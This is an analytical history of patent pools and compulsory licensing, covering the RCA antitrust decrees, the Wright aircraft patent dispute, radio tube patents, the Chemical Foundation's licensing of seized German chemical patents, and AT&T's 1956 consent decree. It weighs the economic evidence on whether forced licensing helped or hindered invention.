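Four years after the navy helped create RCA, the Federal Trade Commission reported that the company had a near monopoly. The commission then issued a complaint accusing RCA and seven other companies of trying, in the words of Time's *Radio Monopoly?*, to "perpetuate control of the industry beyond the life of existing patents". The agreements gave the charge some support because they covered future inventions, so newer patents could replace the ones that expired.

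The commission dismissed its complaint in 1928. RCA began licensing tube makers the next year, and Time later counted 34 licensed set makers and 14 licensed tube makers.

Time's *Deals in Radio* reported that in 1930 RCA issued about 6.6 million new shares to its owners, General Electric and Westinghouse, which gave them a majority of its stock. In return, they gave RCA factories, the right to manufacture radios, their shares of NBC and all future royalties from the package license, and released it from $32 million of debt. RCA no longer had to buy its radios from them, but they now controlled it.

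The Justice Department sued in May 1930, alleging that the radio group's companies had conspired to dictate the terms on which competitors could use the group's patents. The department wanted the companies to take back their patents and favored an open pool without restrictive licenses. RCA replied that the patents were its main asset and that losing them would destroy it.

RCA also had reason to avoid defeat at trial because it could lose its station licenses. The Radio Act of 1927 directed regulators to cancel the licenses of any company that a federal court finally found guilty of monopolizing radio communication through control of equipment. After the tube ruling, Time's *RPA v. RCA* noted that this provision reflected Congress's suspicion of an "air trust". RCA kept its stations after that case, which concerned a sales condition, but a monopoly verdict would have endangered NBC far more.

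By October 1932 the government had narrowed its demands. In Archer's record of a meeting that month, the Justice Department insisted that General Electric and Westinghouse give up their RCA stock, but did not ask RCA to license anyone. Warren Olney, who was handling the case, wrote the next day that RCA had to be able to "stand on its own feet". The Depression had hit the company hard, and a decree that bankrupted it would have left General Electric and Westinghouse with one fewer competitor.

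### What the 1932 decree took away

The companies agreed to the decree on November 21, 1932, without a trial or any finding of guilt. Under *United States v. Radio Corporation of America et al* (1932), General Electric and Westinghouse had three months to give about half of their RCA common shares to their own shareholders, and three years to dispose of the rest. They could not knowingly sell more than 150,000 common shares to any one buyer, which prevented them from handing control to a single ally. General Electric's shareholders received one RCA share for every six General Electric shares.

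General Electric's and Westinghouse's representatives had ten days to leave RCA's board, but Owen Young of General Electric, who had assembled the radio group, and Andrew Robertson of Westinghouse could stay up to five months.

The decree also ended the exclusive rights in eight agreements, from General Electric's 1919 deal with RCA to the 1930 reorganization. RCA, General Electric and Westinghouse could each license their own patents to anyone and enter any part of the business. They could not make new agreements to divide markets in violation of the antitrust laws. The court dismissed the case against AT&T the same day. It left in place RCA's agreements with foreign companies to divide the world, but gave the defendants two and a half years to renegotiate them before a possible trial.

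### What it left RCA

The decree neither required RCA to grant licenses nor limited what it could charge for them, although EBSCO's account claims that RCA now had to license any applicant. According to the same account, RCA could also no longer force manufacturers to use its tubes, but RCA had abandoned the clause requiring this four years earlier.

RCA kept its most valuable rights through a private agreement that the Justice Department had approved and the companies filed with the decree. RCA could still use the radio patents of General Electric, Westinghouse and AT&T without payment, license them to other manufacturers and keep all the royalties. These rights were no longer exclusive, but RCA could still license all the patents together. For two and a half years, General Electric and Westinghouse could not make receivers in competition with RCA, and after that they had to pay it the usual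 royalty on any they made.

RCA also owed the two companies $17.9 million. They canceled $8.9 million of the debt, took an unprofitable New York office building as payment for $4.7 million, and accepted RCA bonds for the remaining $4.3 million. In its annual report, RCA denied breaking the law and described itself as "completely self-contained".

### Did the decree open the industry?

The argument that the radio group's control was broken up rests on General Electric and Westinghouse, which had owned RCA and were now free to compete with it. AT&T could return to making radios. A manufacturer that disliked RCA's terms could, in principle, ask each of the other patent owners for a license.

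But most of the new manufacturers had entered the industry before the decree, either by ignoring RCA's patents in the early 1920s or by taking its license after 1927. The courts had also already opened the market for tubes in new sets. For a radio maker in 1933, separate licenses from four companies were much less useful than one that covered everything. RCA still sold that license, and it no longer had to share the income or answer to two larger companies.

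The decree therefore changed RCA's ownership more than it changed other manufacturers' need for RCA licenses. Archer, who approved of the outcome, reached much the same conclusion, writing that RCA "really gave up but one important right", its exclusive right to manufacture. Archer had reason to flatter Sarnoff, but the decree did not address licensing, which supports his conclusion.

RCA's position also outlasted the patents at issue in 1932. Patents lasted 17 years, so every patent in force at the time of the decree had expired by the end of 1949. By then RCA had built up its own laboratories and had new patents to license, including many on television.

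The government sued again, and in 1958 RCA accepted a decree that dealt directly with licensing. AT&T had accepted a decree opening its patents two years earlier. According to Time, RCA agreed to put about 100 color television patents into a royalty-free pool and to make at least 12,000 other existing patents free to everyone.

The separation of ownership lasted longer but was not permanent either. A federal court ended the 1932 decree at RCA's request and with the government's consent. In December 1985, RCA was preparing to merge with General Electric, according to the Los Angeles Times article *RCA Grew From Radio Pioneer to Major Firm*.

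## Were the patent deadlocks in aviation and radio real?

Writers on patents often cite the aircraft pool and the founding of RCA as evidence that private owners can block a whole technology. In the standard account, the owners of the essential patents could not agree, production stalled, and the government had to step in. Barnett finds the aviation version of this account in a National Research Council report, a speech by the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division and several well-known books. The economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine wrote in 2012 that the Wright brothers had blocked innovation for nearly 20 years. In the New Yorker, James Surowiecki wrote that without Congress "we might still be flying around in blimps".

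In the 1920s, the magazine Radio Broadcast wrote that no company after the First World War had enough patents to run a profitable transoceanic service or even to manufacture modern tube equipment, and that the navy therefore encouraged the creation of RCA.

Barnett and the researchers Ron Katznelson and John Howells think both stories are largely wrong. Their case is stronger for aircraft than for radio tubes.

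### Aircraft makers kept building

Katznelson and Howells studied how manufacturers behaved during the Wright patent dispute. According to *The Patent Wars*, a summary on a website about the Wright brothers, they found that production, patenting and investment all rose in the years before 1917 because companies expected war orders. The court rulings of 1913 and 1914 did not reverse the trend, and Wright-Martin's demand for royalties had little effect. Industry members repeatedly told the government that they could fill larger orders.

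Barnett checked this work against other sources, including an industry chronicle that lists new aircraft makers by year. The figures are minimums:

| Year | New aircraft makers | The Wrights' suit against Curtiss |
|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 23 | Filed in August |
| 1910 | 52 | Injunction ordered in January, suspended in June |
| 1911 | 64 | No injunction in force |
| 1912 | 43 | No injunction in force |
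| 1913 | 29 | Trial court rules for the Wrights in February |
| 1914 | 19 | Appeals court agrees in January |

The number of new companies fell by about a third in each of 1912, 1913 and 1914, although the trial court had not yet ruled in 1912. If the rulings had deterred newcomers, the decline should have steepened in 1913 and 1914, so it does not clearly support the standard account. However, the list does not show how many of these companies ever sold an aircraft, and it cannot show how many more would have started without the lawsuit.

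Charles Hayward, who described the industry in a 1912 book, also thought the litigation had barely affected the market. Amateurs were copying Curtiss's design because no injunction was in force. The Wrights left most users of their invention alone and let people use it free for experiments. Hayward's descriptions of the competing aircraft fill more than 100 pages. The book came out before the Wrights won at trial, so it cannot show how builders reacted to the ruling.

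In Oxford University Press's *How the US government invented and exploited the “patent troll” hold-up myth*, Howells and Katznelson say the Wrights licensed their patent early and widely and never stopped Curtiss's manufacturing with an injunction, so he was free to build the country's leading aircraft business. No court closed his factory, but he needed money and a good lawyer to escape the orders of 1910 and 1914, so his survival is weak evidence of how a workshop building five aircraft a year would have fared.

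Something other than patents must explain why the United States fell so far behind Europe in aviation, and the historian Tom Crouch, quoted in Conversable Economist's *After the Wright Brothers Why Did US Mostly Lose the Airplane Market* (2015), points to government spending. He cites a congressional study showing that between 1908 and 1913 Germany spent $28 million on aviation, England $3 million and the United States $435,000. That put the United States in 13th place, behind Chile, Greece and Brazil. Apart from naval crews in Curtiss flying boats, every American who flew in combat in the First World War used an aircraft designed in Europe.

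Crouch finds little solid evidence that the patent suits seriously affected American aviation. His spending figures explain the gap with Europe well, since an American builder free of patent worries would still have had few customers. But they can't measure how much the patent added to the problem, because weak demand and a lawsuit can hold an industry back at the same time.

The jump in production after the patent pool began is also weak evidence for the standard account, because military demand jumped at the same time. Between 1916 and 1918, American military aviation grew from 311 people to 195,023.

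### Who was holding up whom?

Katznelson and Howells reverse the accusation of hold-up, arguing that the government could threaten Wright-Martin but not the other way round. They trace the standard account to letters in which officials called enforcement of the patent "injurious to the development of aircraft" without giving evidence. Those letters helped persuade Congress to authorise condemnation, and officials then used the threat of condemnation to force the royalty down to about 1 percent.

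The argument depends on the government being a monopsonist, a buyer so dominant that its suppliers have nowhere else to sell. According to a 2025 Cato Institute article on patents and powerful buyers, economic theory doesn't predict a particular price when one seller faces one buyer. The price depends on what each side can do if they fail to agree. Wright-Martin could sue for compensation in the Court of Claims, which was slow and expensive. The government could condemn the patent or order from someone else. In 1916 the military placed its first large aircraft order, for 74 machines, with Curtiss and bought none from Wright.

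Wright-Martin's request for a 5 percent royalty was not obviously excessive. *The Patent Wars* reports that European manufacturers typically paid more for aviation patents and that the American military was paying 18 percent on machine guns. Officials were probably more worried about the total cost than the rate, given how many aircraft they needed.

The 1 percent figure is roughly right for Wright-Martin's share, which was initially 1.35 percent of a $10,000 aircraft and fell to about 0.7 percent after the 1918 reduction. Both percentages would double for a $5,000 training aircraft.

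The monopsony argument fits 1917 much better than the years before it. Barnett puts the military's share of American aircraft sales at 31 percent in 1914, 15 percent in 1915, 35 percent in 1916 and 94 percent in 1917. When Wright-Martin sent its letter in December 1916, manufacturers were still selling most of their aircraft to other customers, and the patent was a serious legal risk on those sales.

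Barnett also argues that military suppliers had no reason to fear an injunction, because a federal appeals court had interpreted the 1910 compensation law in 1914 as protecting the government's contractors. The Supreme Court rejected that interpretation in March 1918, so an aircraft maker in early 1917 could still have faced a lawsuit.

Even a ban on injunctions would not have spared manufacturers the cost of patent claims. Government contracts customarily included a "save harmless" clause, according to Bittlingmayer. This clause required the manufacturer to reimburse the government for any compensation a patent owner won from it. A small company could therefore face a ruinous bill years after delivering its aircraft.

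The government could have solved this problem without a pool by agreeing to pay any patent claims itself, as the navy did for radio suppliers in 1918. According to Barnett's chronology, it did so for aircraft contractors as early as April 1917. If that date is right, manufacturers could safely start work without the pool, which began in July. But the pool gave officials a price they knew in advance and had already pushed down, instead of leaving the Court of Claims to decide what the government owed.

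*Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma* describes the benefit similarly, as access to many patents without separate negotiations or long litigation. This is a more modest explanation than a rescue or a plot. Even if no factory had stopped production, officials about to spend enormous sums had good reason to want patent costs settled first.

### Did the low royalty discourage invention?

Howells and Katznelson suspect that the pool did lasting damage because inventors who expected little or nothing for a patent had less reason to invest in one. In their summary for Oxford University Press, they report that aviation patenting slowed after 1917 and that aircraft sales hardly grew for a decade. They present their explanation as a hypothesis and ask other researchers to test it.

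The decline in patenting is poor evidence on its own that the pool discouraged invention, because the pool began just before the aircraft market collapsed. Companies that had lost their military contracts would have spent less on research under any patent rules, and cheap surplus aircraft made new designs harder to sell. A better test is to compare patenting on wings and controls with patenting on engines, which went through the same slump but were not covered by the pool. If the pool discouraged invention, patenting on wings and controls should have fallen further.

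### The replies

Patent lawyer Matt Levy responded to Katznelson and Howells in *Yes, The Aviation Industry Was Nearly Derailed by the Wright Brothers’ Patent* (Patent Progress, 2015). By Levy's account, they had questioned whether Wright-Martin ever demanded a 5 percent royalty with a $10,000 yearly minimum, because historians had relied on two government letters for the claim. Levy found a December 19, 1916 report of the demand in the New York Times archive. According to its subheading, many companies might have to close. Wright-Martin's president told the newspaper, "If they cannot pay the $10,000, they cannot make good airplanes." The magazine Aero World called the terms "practically prohibitive" for most American builders.

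The newspaper report shows that officials did not invent Wright-Martin's demand. It is weaker evidence of the demand's effects, because it appeared one day after Wright-Martin sent its letter and could only predict closures. The pool replaced the demanded terms seven months later. Barnett, who largely agrees with Katznelson and Howells, cites the same report but does not think it is enough to support the standard account of a patent deadlock.

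Levy also quotes a 1914 newspaper that said aviation had been "dormant" since the Wrights' court victory and that everyone in the industry was afraid to move. The quote shows how the ruling looked to someone at the time, but the newspaper was exaggerating, since at least 19 aircraft makers started that year.

Bittlingmayer claims that some companies hesitated to accept government contracts because they feared patent suits, but he does not name the companies, and his evidence could be firmer. For his account of the dispute, he cites congressional testimony by Brigadier General William Mitchell and a 1933 Court of Claims decision, both from more than 15 years after the events. Mitchell also quoted a congressman who thought the patent fight had been "merely a serious crisis for two airplane companies". The pool association brought the 1933 case to recover unpaid royalties, so it had an interest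 in showing that the pool had been useful.

The save-harmless clause makes it believable that the companies hesitated over contracts, but it does not show that they refused them. The manufacturers that paid Wright-Martin had reached a deal, even if they disliked the price. On the present evidence, the aircraft dispute was mainly about how much manufacturers and the government would pay, and it threatened small builders more than it threatened aircraft production as a whole.

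Several people in this argument also had a stake in modern patent policy. Levy had been patent counsel at the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies that are often sued over patents. He wrote the reply as Congress was preparing to consider patent reform again. On the other side, Katznelson used the Wright case in the Cato Institute's *83 Billion Patent Litigation Fallacy* to attack the Obama administration's policy on companies that license patents without making products. He had also petitioned a White House office to correct its report on the subject. The Innovation Alliance, which campaigns for strong patent rights, republished Howells and Katznelson's summary.

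Barnett is not a completely independent source either. The acknowledgements in Haber and Lamoreaux (2021) list him as an essay writer, and Howells and Katznelson as conference participants, in the same Hoover Institution project on intellectual property. He did check their evidence and correct them on one radio injunction. The sales and company counts don't depend much on anyone's politics. Claims about why officials wrote their letters need more caution, since an official can write a letter that lacks evidence without being dishonest.

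### What the courts did to the radio tube

Barnett makes a similar argument about radio, drawing on a separate paper by Howells and Katznelson about vacuum tube patents. De Forest kept selling tubes after the 1916 ruling that his triode infringed Marconi's Fleming patent. The court suspended its injunction in October 1916 after he posted a $3,000 bond and agreed to file regular accounts. Marconi tried to restore the injunction in January 1917 and failed. By the time an appeals court upheld the ruling that May, the United States was at war and the government had taken over commercial radio.

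De Forest and his tube maker sold thousands of triodes between 1914 and 1918, and inventors kept patenting improvements to vacuum tubes. The number of radio stations grew quickly after 1911, when a law requiring wireless equipment on certain ships took effect. Barnett adds that radio had other problems a patent settlement could not have solved. Early equipment was unreliable, and few people had yet thought of broadcasting music and news to the public.

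These figures show that radio grew before the war despite the lawsuit, but manufacturers may still have had to take it into account. De Forest was already in the business and fighting the case, whereas a new company would have had to decide whether to build a factory for a product that a court had just found to infringe.

Howells and Katznelson think such a company had less to fear than historians assume. They read the 1916 ruling as covering the triode only when it detected radio signals, so de Forest could still sell it for amplifying signals or generating radio waves. De Forest apparently read it the same way. During the appeal, his company stopped advertising the tube as a detector, and after the war he sold a version called the Oscillion for generating waves.

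Barnett found a court order that complicates this reading. In July 1917 the trial court extended the injunction to amplifiers but not to oscillators. A court held in 1919 that the Oscillion infringed as well, but another ruled in 1922 that amplifiers did not infringe after all. In 1935 the Court of Claims decided that even the triode detectors the navy had used fell outside Fleming's patent.

If the 1935 judges were right, the patent had never blocked the triode, but they decided this 13 years after the patent expired. In 1919 a careful manufacturer had to assume that it might block the triode. The manufacturer also could not easily rely on the distinction between uses, since a customer could buy a tube as an amplifier and then use it as a detector. Barnett accepts that this uncertainty could have discouraged investment, but thinks the companies' later agreements and the industry's growth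 make the concern unimportant.

### Seventeen months after the war

The period after the war is the hardest test of Barnett's argument. In February 1919 the government lifted its ban on radio equipment aboard commercial ships, which opened a market for tubes outside military contracts. General Electric and AT&T did not sign their agreement until July 1920, 17 months later.

Barnett's best evidence that the companies could solve the problem themselves is the arrangement of April 1919, under which Moorhead assembled tubes for de Forest and Marconi sold them. Two opponents in a patent suit had found a way to supply tubes within two months of the market's reopening, before RCA existed and without a government order.

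But de Forest had already sold most of his rights to AT&T. His remaining rights covered tubes and equipment for amateurs, the government, and the broadcasting and reception of news and music, so he could not give Marconi the right to equip merchant ships for ordinary commercial traffic. The private arrangement worked for amateurs but left out merchant ships, the customers the navy was most worried about. Nine months after it began, Admiral Hepburn was still asking General Electric and AT&T to settle so that ships could buy tubes.

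The deadlock could not have lasted indefinitely, because Fleming's patent was due to expire in November 1922, freeing AT&T from it. Barnett argues that this weakened American Marconi's position and gave it a reason to sell. But AT&T also had a reason to wait for the patent to expire. Two more years without a good supply of tubes would have mattered to shipowners, even if the delay made little difference to radio's long-term development.

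Barnett regards RCA as an ordinary response by patent owners to a problem they foresaw, and the navy as a large customer that bargained hard. But the navy had also bought important radio patents itself. General Electric and AT&T signed about six months after Hepburn's letter. The timing is consistent with navy pressure, but also with the two companies having already been close to a deal.

The deadlock over tubes for commercial use was probably real, though it was short and covered only part of the industry. The settlement ended it only for the companies inside the group. In 1926–27, Radio Broadcast warned that General Electric's pending suit against de Forest's company over another tube patent could still "put all but one manufacturer out of business".

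### Records that could settle the matter

For aircraft, the most useful records would be the army's and navy's contract files from January to July 1917. If they show that a manufacturer refused an order and cited the Wright patent as its reason, they would supply the evidence the standard account lacks. The contracts would also show whether the government had agreed to pay patent claims before the pool began. Wright-Martin's license agreements and receipts could show who paid, how much, and whether any small builder closed after receiving the December letter.

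Wright State University holds papers from the Wrights' suits in its *Wright Company Patent Litigation* collection. The findings of fact in the Court of Claims' *Manufacturers Aircraft Association, Inc., v. United States* (1933) are useful because the association and the government were opponents, so each had a reason to challenge the other's account. But both had supported the pool in 1917, and neither had much reason to argue that it had been unnecessary. The drafts and letters behind the officials' appeals to Congress would be better evidence on that point. Complaints from manufacturers in those papers would support the officials' account, while calculations of the savings from a lower royalty would support Katznelson and Howells.

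For radio, the regular accounts that de Forest had to file after October 1916 should show whether his sales fell after he lost in court. Moorhead's order books could show whether any of the tubes made after April 1919 went to merchant ships. The Court of Claims case over Marconi's patents may help establish how the navy used the triode, but it cannot show what private customers were unable to buy, because it concerned government use. Letters between General Electric and AT&T from late 1919 would show whether they were already negotiating over the tube when Hepburn wrote to them in January 1920.

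## What happened when governments forced patents open?

The American government threatened to take the main aircraft patents in 1917 but never had to. At the end of the First World War, it took thousands of German chemical patents and arranged for American companies to license them. In 1956 it got AT&T to license nearly 8,000 patents without charge in return for ending an antitrust suit meant to open up the telephone business. Economists have found that American invention rose after both the seizure and the settlement. In chemistry, the full increase took about a decade to appear. After AT&T's settlement, invention rose only outside the telephone business.

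### Dye works that could make explosives

Before World War I, the United States imported most of its dyes and many of its medicines from Germany. German firms also received 70 percent of the American patents granted for synthetic organic compounds between 1900 and 1910, according to *Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012). Manufacturers at the time made these carbon-based chemicals mainly from coal tar. Britain's naval blockade cut off the German supply, and the last shipment of dyes arrived in March 1915.

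Officials worried about weapons as well as cloth. *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1925), the Third Circuit appeals court's opinion on the patents, explains how easily a dye works could switch to munitions. Its workers could make TNT from a coal-tar product with their ordinary equipment. A small change to the last step in making sulphur black, a common dye, produced a high explosive instead. Poison gas came from the same materials and methods.

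Congress gave the government power over the German patents in three steps. The Trading with the Enemy Act of October 1917 let the president license enemy-owned patents to Americans, and he did so through the Federal Trade Commission. The act also created an Alien Property Custodian, who could hold enemy property but sell it only to prevent waste. In March 1918 Congress let the custodian sell such property as if he owned it, normally at public auction to American citizens. The attorney general advised that this power did not cover patents, so Congress added them on November 4, a week before the armistice.

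The custodian, A. Mitchell Palmer, used the new power in December to auction the American business of the German firm Bayer. Sterling Products, a West Virginia company, bought it along with about 1,200 patents. Palmer then realised that Sterling did not have to license the patents to anyone else and could sell them back to Germans after the war. If one company bought several such groups of patents, an American monopoly might replace the German one.

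### The Chemical Foundation

Palmer's staff worked out a different plan with the chemical manufacturers in January 1919. The manufacturers would fund a new corporation, the Chemical Foundation, which would buy the remaining patents in a private sale. The Foundation began receiving them that April. By 1921 it owned 4,764 patents, 874 trademarks and 492 copyrights. It had paid $271,850 for everything, or about $57 per patent if the whole price is counted toward the patents.

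Government lawyers later argued that this price was unrelated to the patents' value. They said officials had started from the cost of obtaining a patent, about $50. Wartime licenses to a small number of the same patents had brought in $300,000 in the previous year alone. The appeals court found instead that the manufacturers could raise only $500,000, and that the Foundation needed about half of that as working capital. The manufacturers had little reason to pay more, because the plan gave their competitors the same right to use the patents.

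The Foundation was to license American citizens and American-controlled companies on equal terms, whether or not they owned its shares. The licenses were nonexclusive, and the government received free ones for its own use. The Foundation could pay dividends of at most 6 percent a year and had to spend any surplus on advancing chemistry. Five trustees chosen by Palmer would control the voting shares for 17 years, the full life of a patent at the time, so the manufacturers who had funded the Foundation could not run it.

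One weakness of these terms was that the Foundation's directors could refuse or revoke a license, though they seem to have done so rarely. By 1925 the Foundation had licensed every applicant but one and had paid no dividends. Moser and Voena count 727 chemical patents that it licensed to 326 American firms, most of them between 1919 and 1922. It collected nearly $700,000 in royalties, about two and a half times what it had paid.

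The plan opened the patents only to Americans, so a German company could not get a license to use its own former invention in the United States. The Foundation had a duty to act against infringers and could in theory have kept out German dyes, much as Wright Aeronautical kept out British aircraft, but German firms were competing in the American market again by 1921.

### A sale with officials on both sides

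In 1922 President Warren Harding's administration sued to undo the sale, which Woodrow Wilson's officials had arranged. Francis Garvan had helped plan the sale as head of the custodian's Bureau of Investigations. In March 1919 he succeeded Palmer as custodian and, within days, also became the Foundation's unpaid president. He then signed the patents over from the government to the company he ran. Two of the custodian's lawyers became lawyers for the Foundation, and the Foundation's five trustees came from the committee that had approved the sale for the government.

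The government claimed that American manufacturers had conspired to acquire the patents cheaply and use them to protect a monopoly. The trial judge and the appeals court rejected this. The appeals judges found that Palmer had thought of the plan and dictated most of its terms, and that the manufacturers had seen little commercial value in patents they would have to share. They relied heavily on Palmer's own testimony, but the government's lawyers had not cross-examined him or contradicted it.

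The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the sale in 1926. The justices assumed that the government was right about the officials' double roles, and that the price was far below the patents' value and too low to count as fair compensation if the owners had not been enemies. The sale was still valid because the Constitution does not stop Congress from confiscating enemy property without paying for it, and Congress had let the president decide how to sell it.

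The ruling therefore has little bearing on what a government can do with its own citizens' patents. If the government had condemned Wright-Martin's patent in 1917, it would have owed the company compensation, as it does under section 1498 when it uses a patent owner's invention.

### American inventors catch up

Moser and Voena tested whether the licenses helped American inventors by comparing narrow subclasses of inventions in the patent office's filing system. Their data cover 128,953 patents granted between 1875 and 1939 in 19 broad classes of chemistry. American companies had licensed German patents in 336 of the subclasses and none in the other 6,912. Tariffs and better scientific training should have helped American inventors in both groups, so if the licenses mattered, American patenting should have risen more in the 336 licensed subclasses.

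Compulsory licensing increased patenting by American inventors. After 1918 they received 0.151 more patents a year in each licensed subclass than the trend in the other subclasses would predict. That was an increase of about 24 percent, since the average subclass produced 0.619 American patents a year between 1919 and 1939. Moser and Voena summarize the increase more cautiously as 20 percent.

The size of the effect depends on which patents are counted and how. It falls to 16 percent without the subclasses that the patent office created after the war. Among patents that mention indigo, it is 68 percent for each additional license. When each patent is counted only in its main subclass, the increase is 8 percent and too imprecise to rule out no effect, although subclasses with more licenses still tend to have more patenting. French inventors, who could not use the licenses, did not patent more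 in the licensed subclasses. This makes it less likely that the absence of German competitors explains the American increase.

A harder problem is that companies chose which patents to license, and they might have picked fields that were about to grow anyway. They seem instead to have picked fields where Americans were behind. Before the seizure, Americans had 50 percent of the patents in the subclasses where companies took licenses, compared with 85 percent across all the subclasses where German patents were available.

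Moser and Voena also repeated the analysis using the number of German patents available in each subclass to predict how many of them companies would license. This removes the companies' choice of licenses from the comparison. The estimated effect was larger, at 0.306 extra patents a year for each license, compared with 0.072 in the simpler estimate.

The second method works only if the seizure did not reflect what American companies wanted. There is some doubt about this, because chemical industry representatives had helped list the patents for the custodian. But the plan was to take all enemy-owned patents in organic chemistry, which left the representatives less room to choose the ones they wanted.

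### What a patent leaves out

The extra American patents first became clearly visible in 1927, and the full effect began in 1931. The patent office took about three years to grant a patent, so inventors must have applied for the first of these in about 1924 and for the main wave from about 1928. Most of the licenses were six to nine years old by 1928.

The German patents often left out details that a skilled chemist needed, despite the duty to disclose an invention. BASF's patents on the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia using nitrogen from the air, specified the temperatures and pressures but were vague about the catalyst, the substance that speeds up the reaction. American firms needed nearly a decade to replicate the process. In a 1923 court case, Louis Freedman, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia, could not make a gout drug from a confiscated German patent.

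The Winthrop Chemical Company acquired Bayer's patents and production equipment but could not work out how to make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell. The authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors, and nobody left knew how to run the equipment.

Du Pont got better help from Levinstein, a British company that had bought a confiscated German dye plant and agreed in a 1916 deal to share what it knew about making indigo. Du Pont's first batches still came out green. The company was trying to learn in months what German firms had learned over six or seven decades, and a recession in 1920 forced it to cut its dye research team from 565 people to 217.

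Manufacturing know-how includes the order of steps, the signs that a batch is going wrong, and the adjustments that rescue it. Much of it is never written down, and people learn it by running the process. A compulsory license takes away the patent owner's right to sue but does not require the owner to teach anyone. In 1919 the German owners had just lost their patents without compensation and had no reason to help.

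Du Pont's later patents suggest that companies learned mainly from making the licensed products themselves. Each license Du Pont held in a patent subclass was associated with 0.051 more Du Pont patents there a year, compared with 0.014 for each license another company held. Moser and Voena caution that Du Pont may also have chosen licenses that suited research it already planned.

American companies could take so long to learn partly because Congress protected them. It put a tariff on dyes in 1916 and raised duties on chemical imports to nearly 30 percent in 1922. Because the tariffs covered licensed and unlicensed fields alike, Moser and Voena can separate the effect of the licenses from that of the tariffs, though they cannot show that the licenses would have worked without the tariffs. An American dye maker facing cheap German imports in 1921 might have gone out of business before it learned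 to use its licenses.

### The German firms kept inventing

The usual objection to compulsory licensing is that inventors who expect to lose control of their patents will invent less. Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2015), in *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention*, looked for this effect in Germany. They collected 79,591 German chemical patents with application dates from 1900 to 1930 and sorted them into 212 fields. In 101 of these, American companies had licensed German-owned patents. The table shows German inventors' average applications per field and year:

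| Type of field | Until 1918 | After 1918 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With licensed patents | 10.77 | 16.49 | +5.72 |
| Without licensed patents | 5.05 | 5.54 | +0.49 |

Patenting rose by 5.23 more applications a year in the licensed fields than in the others. Growing demand or scientific advances in those fields may explain some of this difference, but they should also have increased patenting by foreign inventors. After accounting for foreign patenting, Baten and colleagues estimated the extra increase at 2.97 applications a year, or 28 percent of the earlier average.

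Some of these patents were worth little. German patent owners paid an annual fee that rose steeply, so they tended to drop patents that were not earning money. Among patents kept for at least five years, the increase was 17 percent. The 50 firms that had lost patents, led by Bayer and BASF, also increased their applications. They applied for 0.42 more patents per field per year than other German firms, compared with an earlier average of 0.46.

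Baten and colleagues think competition explains the result. A firm with a secure monopoly on a dye has little reason to improve it, but it has to keep inventing once American rivals can make the same dye. The increase was largest in fields that had had the least competition, which fits this explanation. However, patenting in the licensed fields may have been growing slightly faster even before 1918, so the licenses may not explain the whole increase. Baten and colleagues count 1,246 patents that American companies licensed, while Moser and Voena count 727.

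The German firms' situation was also unusual. The American seizure did not affect their patents at home, and they could treat it as the result of a war that was now over. They soon trusted the American system again. German inventors received 259 American chemical patents in 1911, only 32 in 1919, and 353 in 1930. Inventors who expected a government to force licenses every few years might behave differently.

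### The transistor comes with lessons

AT&T's research company, Bell Laboratories, invented the transistor in 1947. Like de Forest's triode, the transistor could amplify a signal, but it was a small piece of solid material with no filament to burn out. It became a general-purpose technology, one that many industries use and that prompts further inventions in them.

AT&T began licensing its transistor patents in 1952 and held symposia to teach other companies' engineers about the technology. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2022), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, found that the transistor then spread much faster, including into other fields of technology, and that the licenses and symposia both played important roles. A later cut in royalties did not speed up the spread further, and Nagler and colleagues conclude that access and teaching mattered more than the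 exact price.

The German chemical firms had been unwilling to teach the dye makers how to use their patents, while AT&T invited its licensees to symposia to learn. The two technologies differ in too many ways for this comparison alone to prove much. But the dye makers' troubles suggest that a license is worth more when the inventor also explains how to use the technology, and Nagler and colleagues' finding on the symposia supports this.

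AT&T began offering transistor licenses in 1952, before the 1956 consent decree and without a court order. The government had been suing the company since January 1949, partly over its refusal to license patents, so AT&T had good reason to appear generous. Gordon Moore, who co-founded Intel, later credited the suit with allowing independent chip makers "to really get started".

### What AT&T gave up in 1956

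The 1949 suit was about telephone equipment. AT&T controlled 98 percent of the country's long-distance facilities and 85 percent of its local ones. AT&T's local companies bought all their equipment from its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, which made more than 90 percent of American telecommunications equipment. The government wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies. It also wanted AT&T to buy equipment by competitive bidding and to license its patents for reasonable royalties.

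The Defense Department helped AT&T get the case frozen in early 1952, during the Korean War. Bell Laboratories had worked on radar during the Second World War and was now running Sandia, one of the main nuclear weapons laboratories. After Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953, the new attorney general asked AT&T to suggest concessions that would cause it "no real injury". In 1954 AT&T offered to license its patents. By then its shares had gained about 11 percent more than expected from the market's movements, with a sharp rise in March as the settlement talks progressed.

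The U.S. government and AT&T agreed to a consent decree on January 24, 1956. AT&T kept its telephone monopoly and Western Electric but had to stay out of every business except telecommunications. It also had to license its 7,820 existing patents, 1.3 percent of American patents then in force, royalty-free to anyone who applied. The free licenses did not extend to RCA, General Electric and Westinghouse, its old partners in the radio group, because they already had cross-licenses. AT&T could charge reasonable royalties on patents it obtained later.

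Antitrust officials called the decree a major victory. A House subcommittee investigated the decree and in 1959 called it "devoid of merit", because Western Electric was still the Bell companies' only supplier.

### Comparing Bell's patents with their neighbours

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) studied how other inventors used Bell's patents. New patents cite the earlier ones they build on, so counting citations gives a rough measure of how much later work a patent led to. The difficulty is estimating how often others would have cited Bell's patents without the decree.

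The researchers matched each Bell patent with other owners' patents that were published in the same year, belonged to the same technology class, and had the same number of citations before 1949. For instance, they compared a 1945 Bell patent that had three early citations only with other owners' 1945 patents in its class that also had three.

In the 2017 working paper version, Watzinger and colleagues used only Bell patents from before 1949, so that AT&T could not have changed what it patented in response to the suit. They matched 4,533 of these to 70,180 patents in a comparison group.

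Other companies cited the two groups of patents about equally often from 1949 to 1954. In 1955 they began to cite Bell's patents more, and the gap closed by 1960, when the average Bell patent in the study expired. The increase began a year before the decree, but AT&T had offered the licenses in 1954, so companies could have known they were coming. Companies that gained nothing from the free licenses did not start citing Bell's patents more, which is good evidence that the licenses caused the change.

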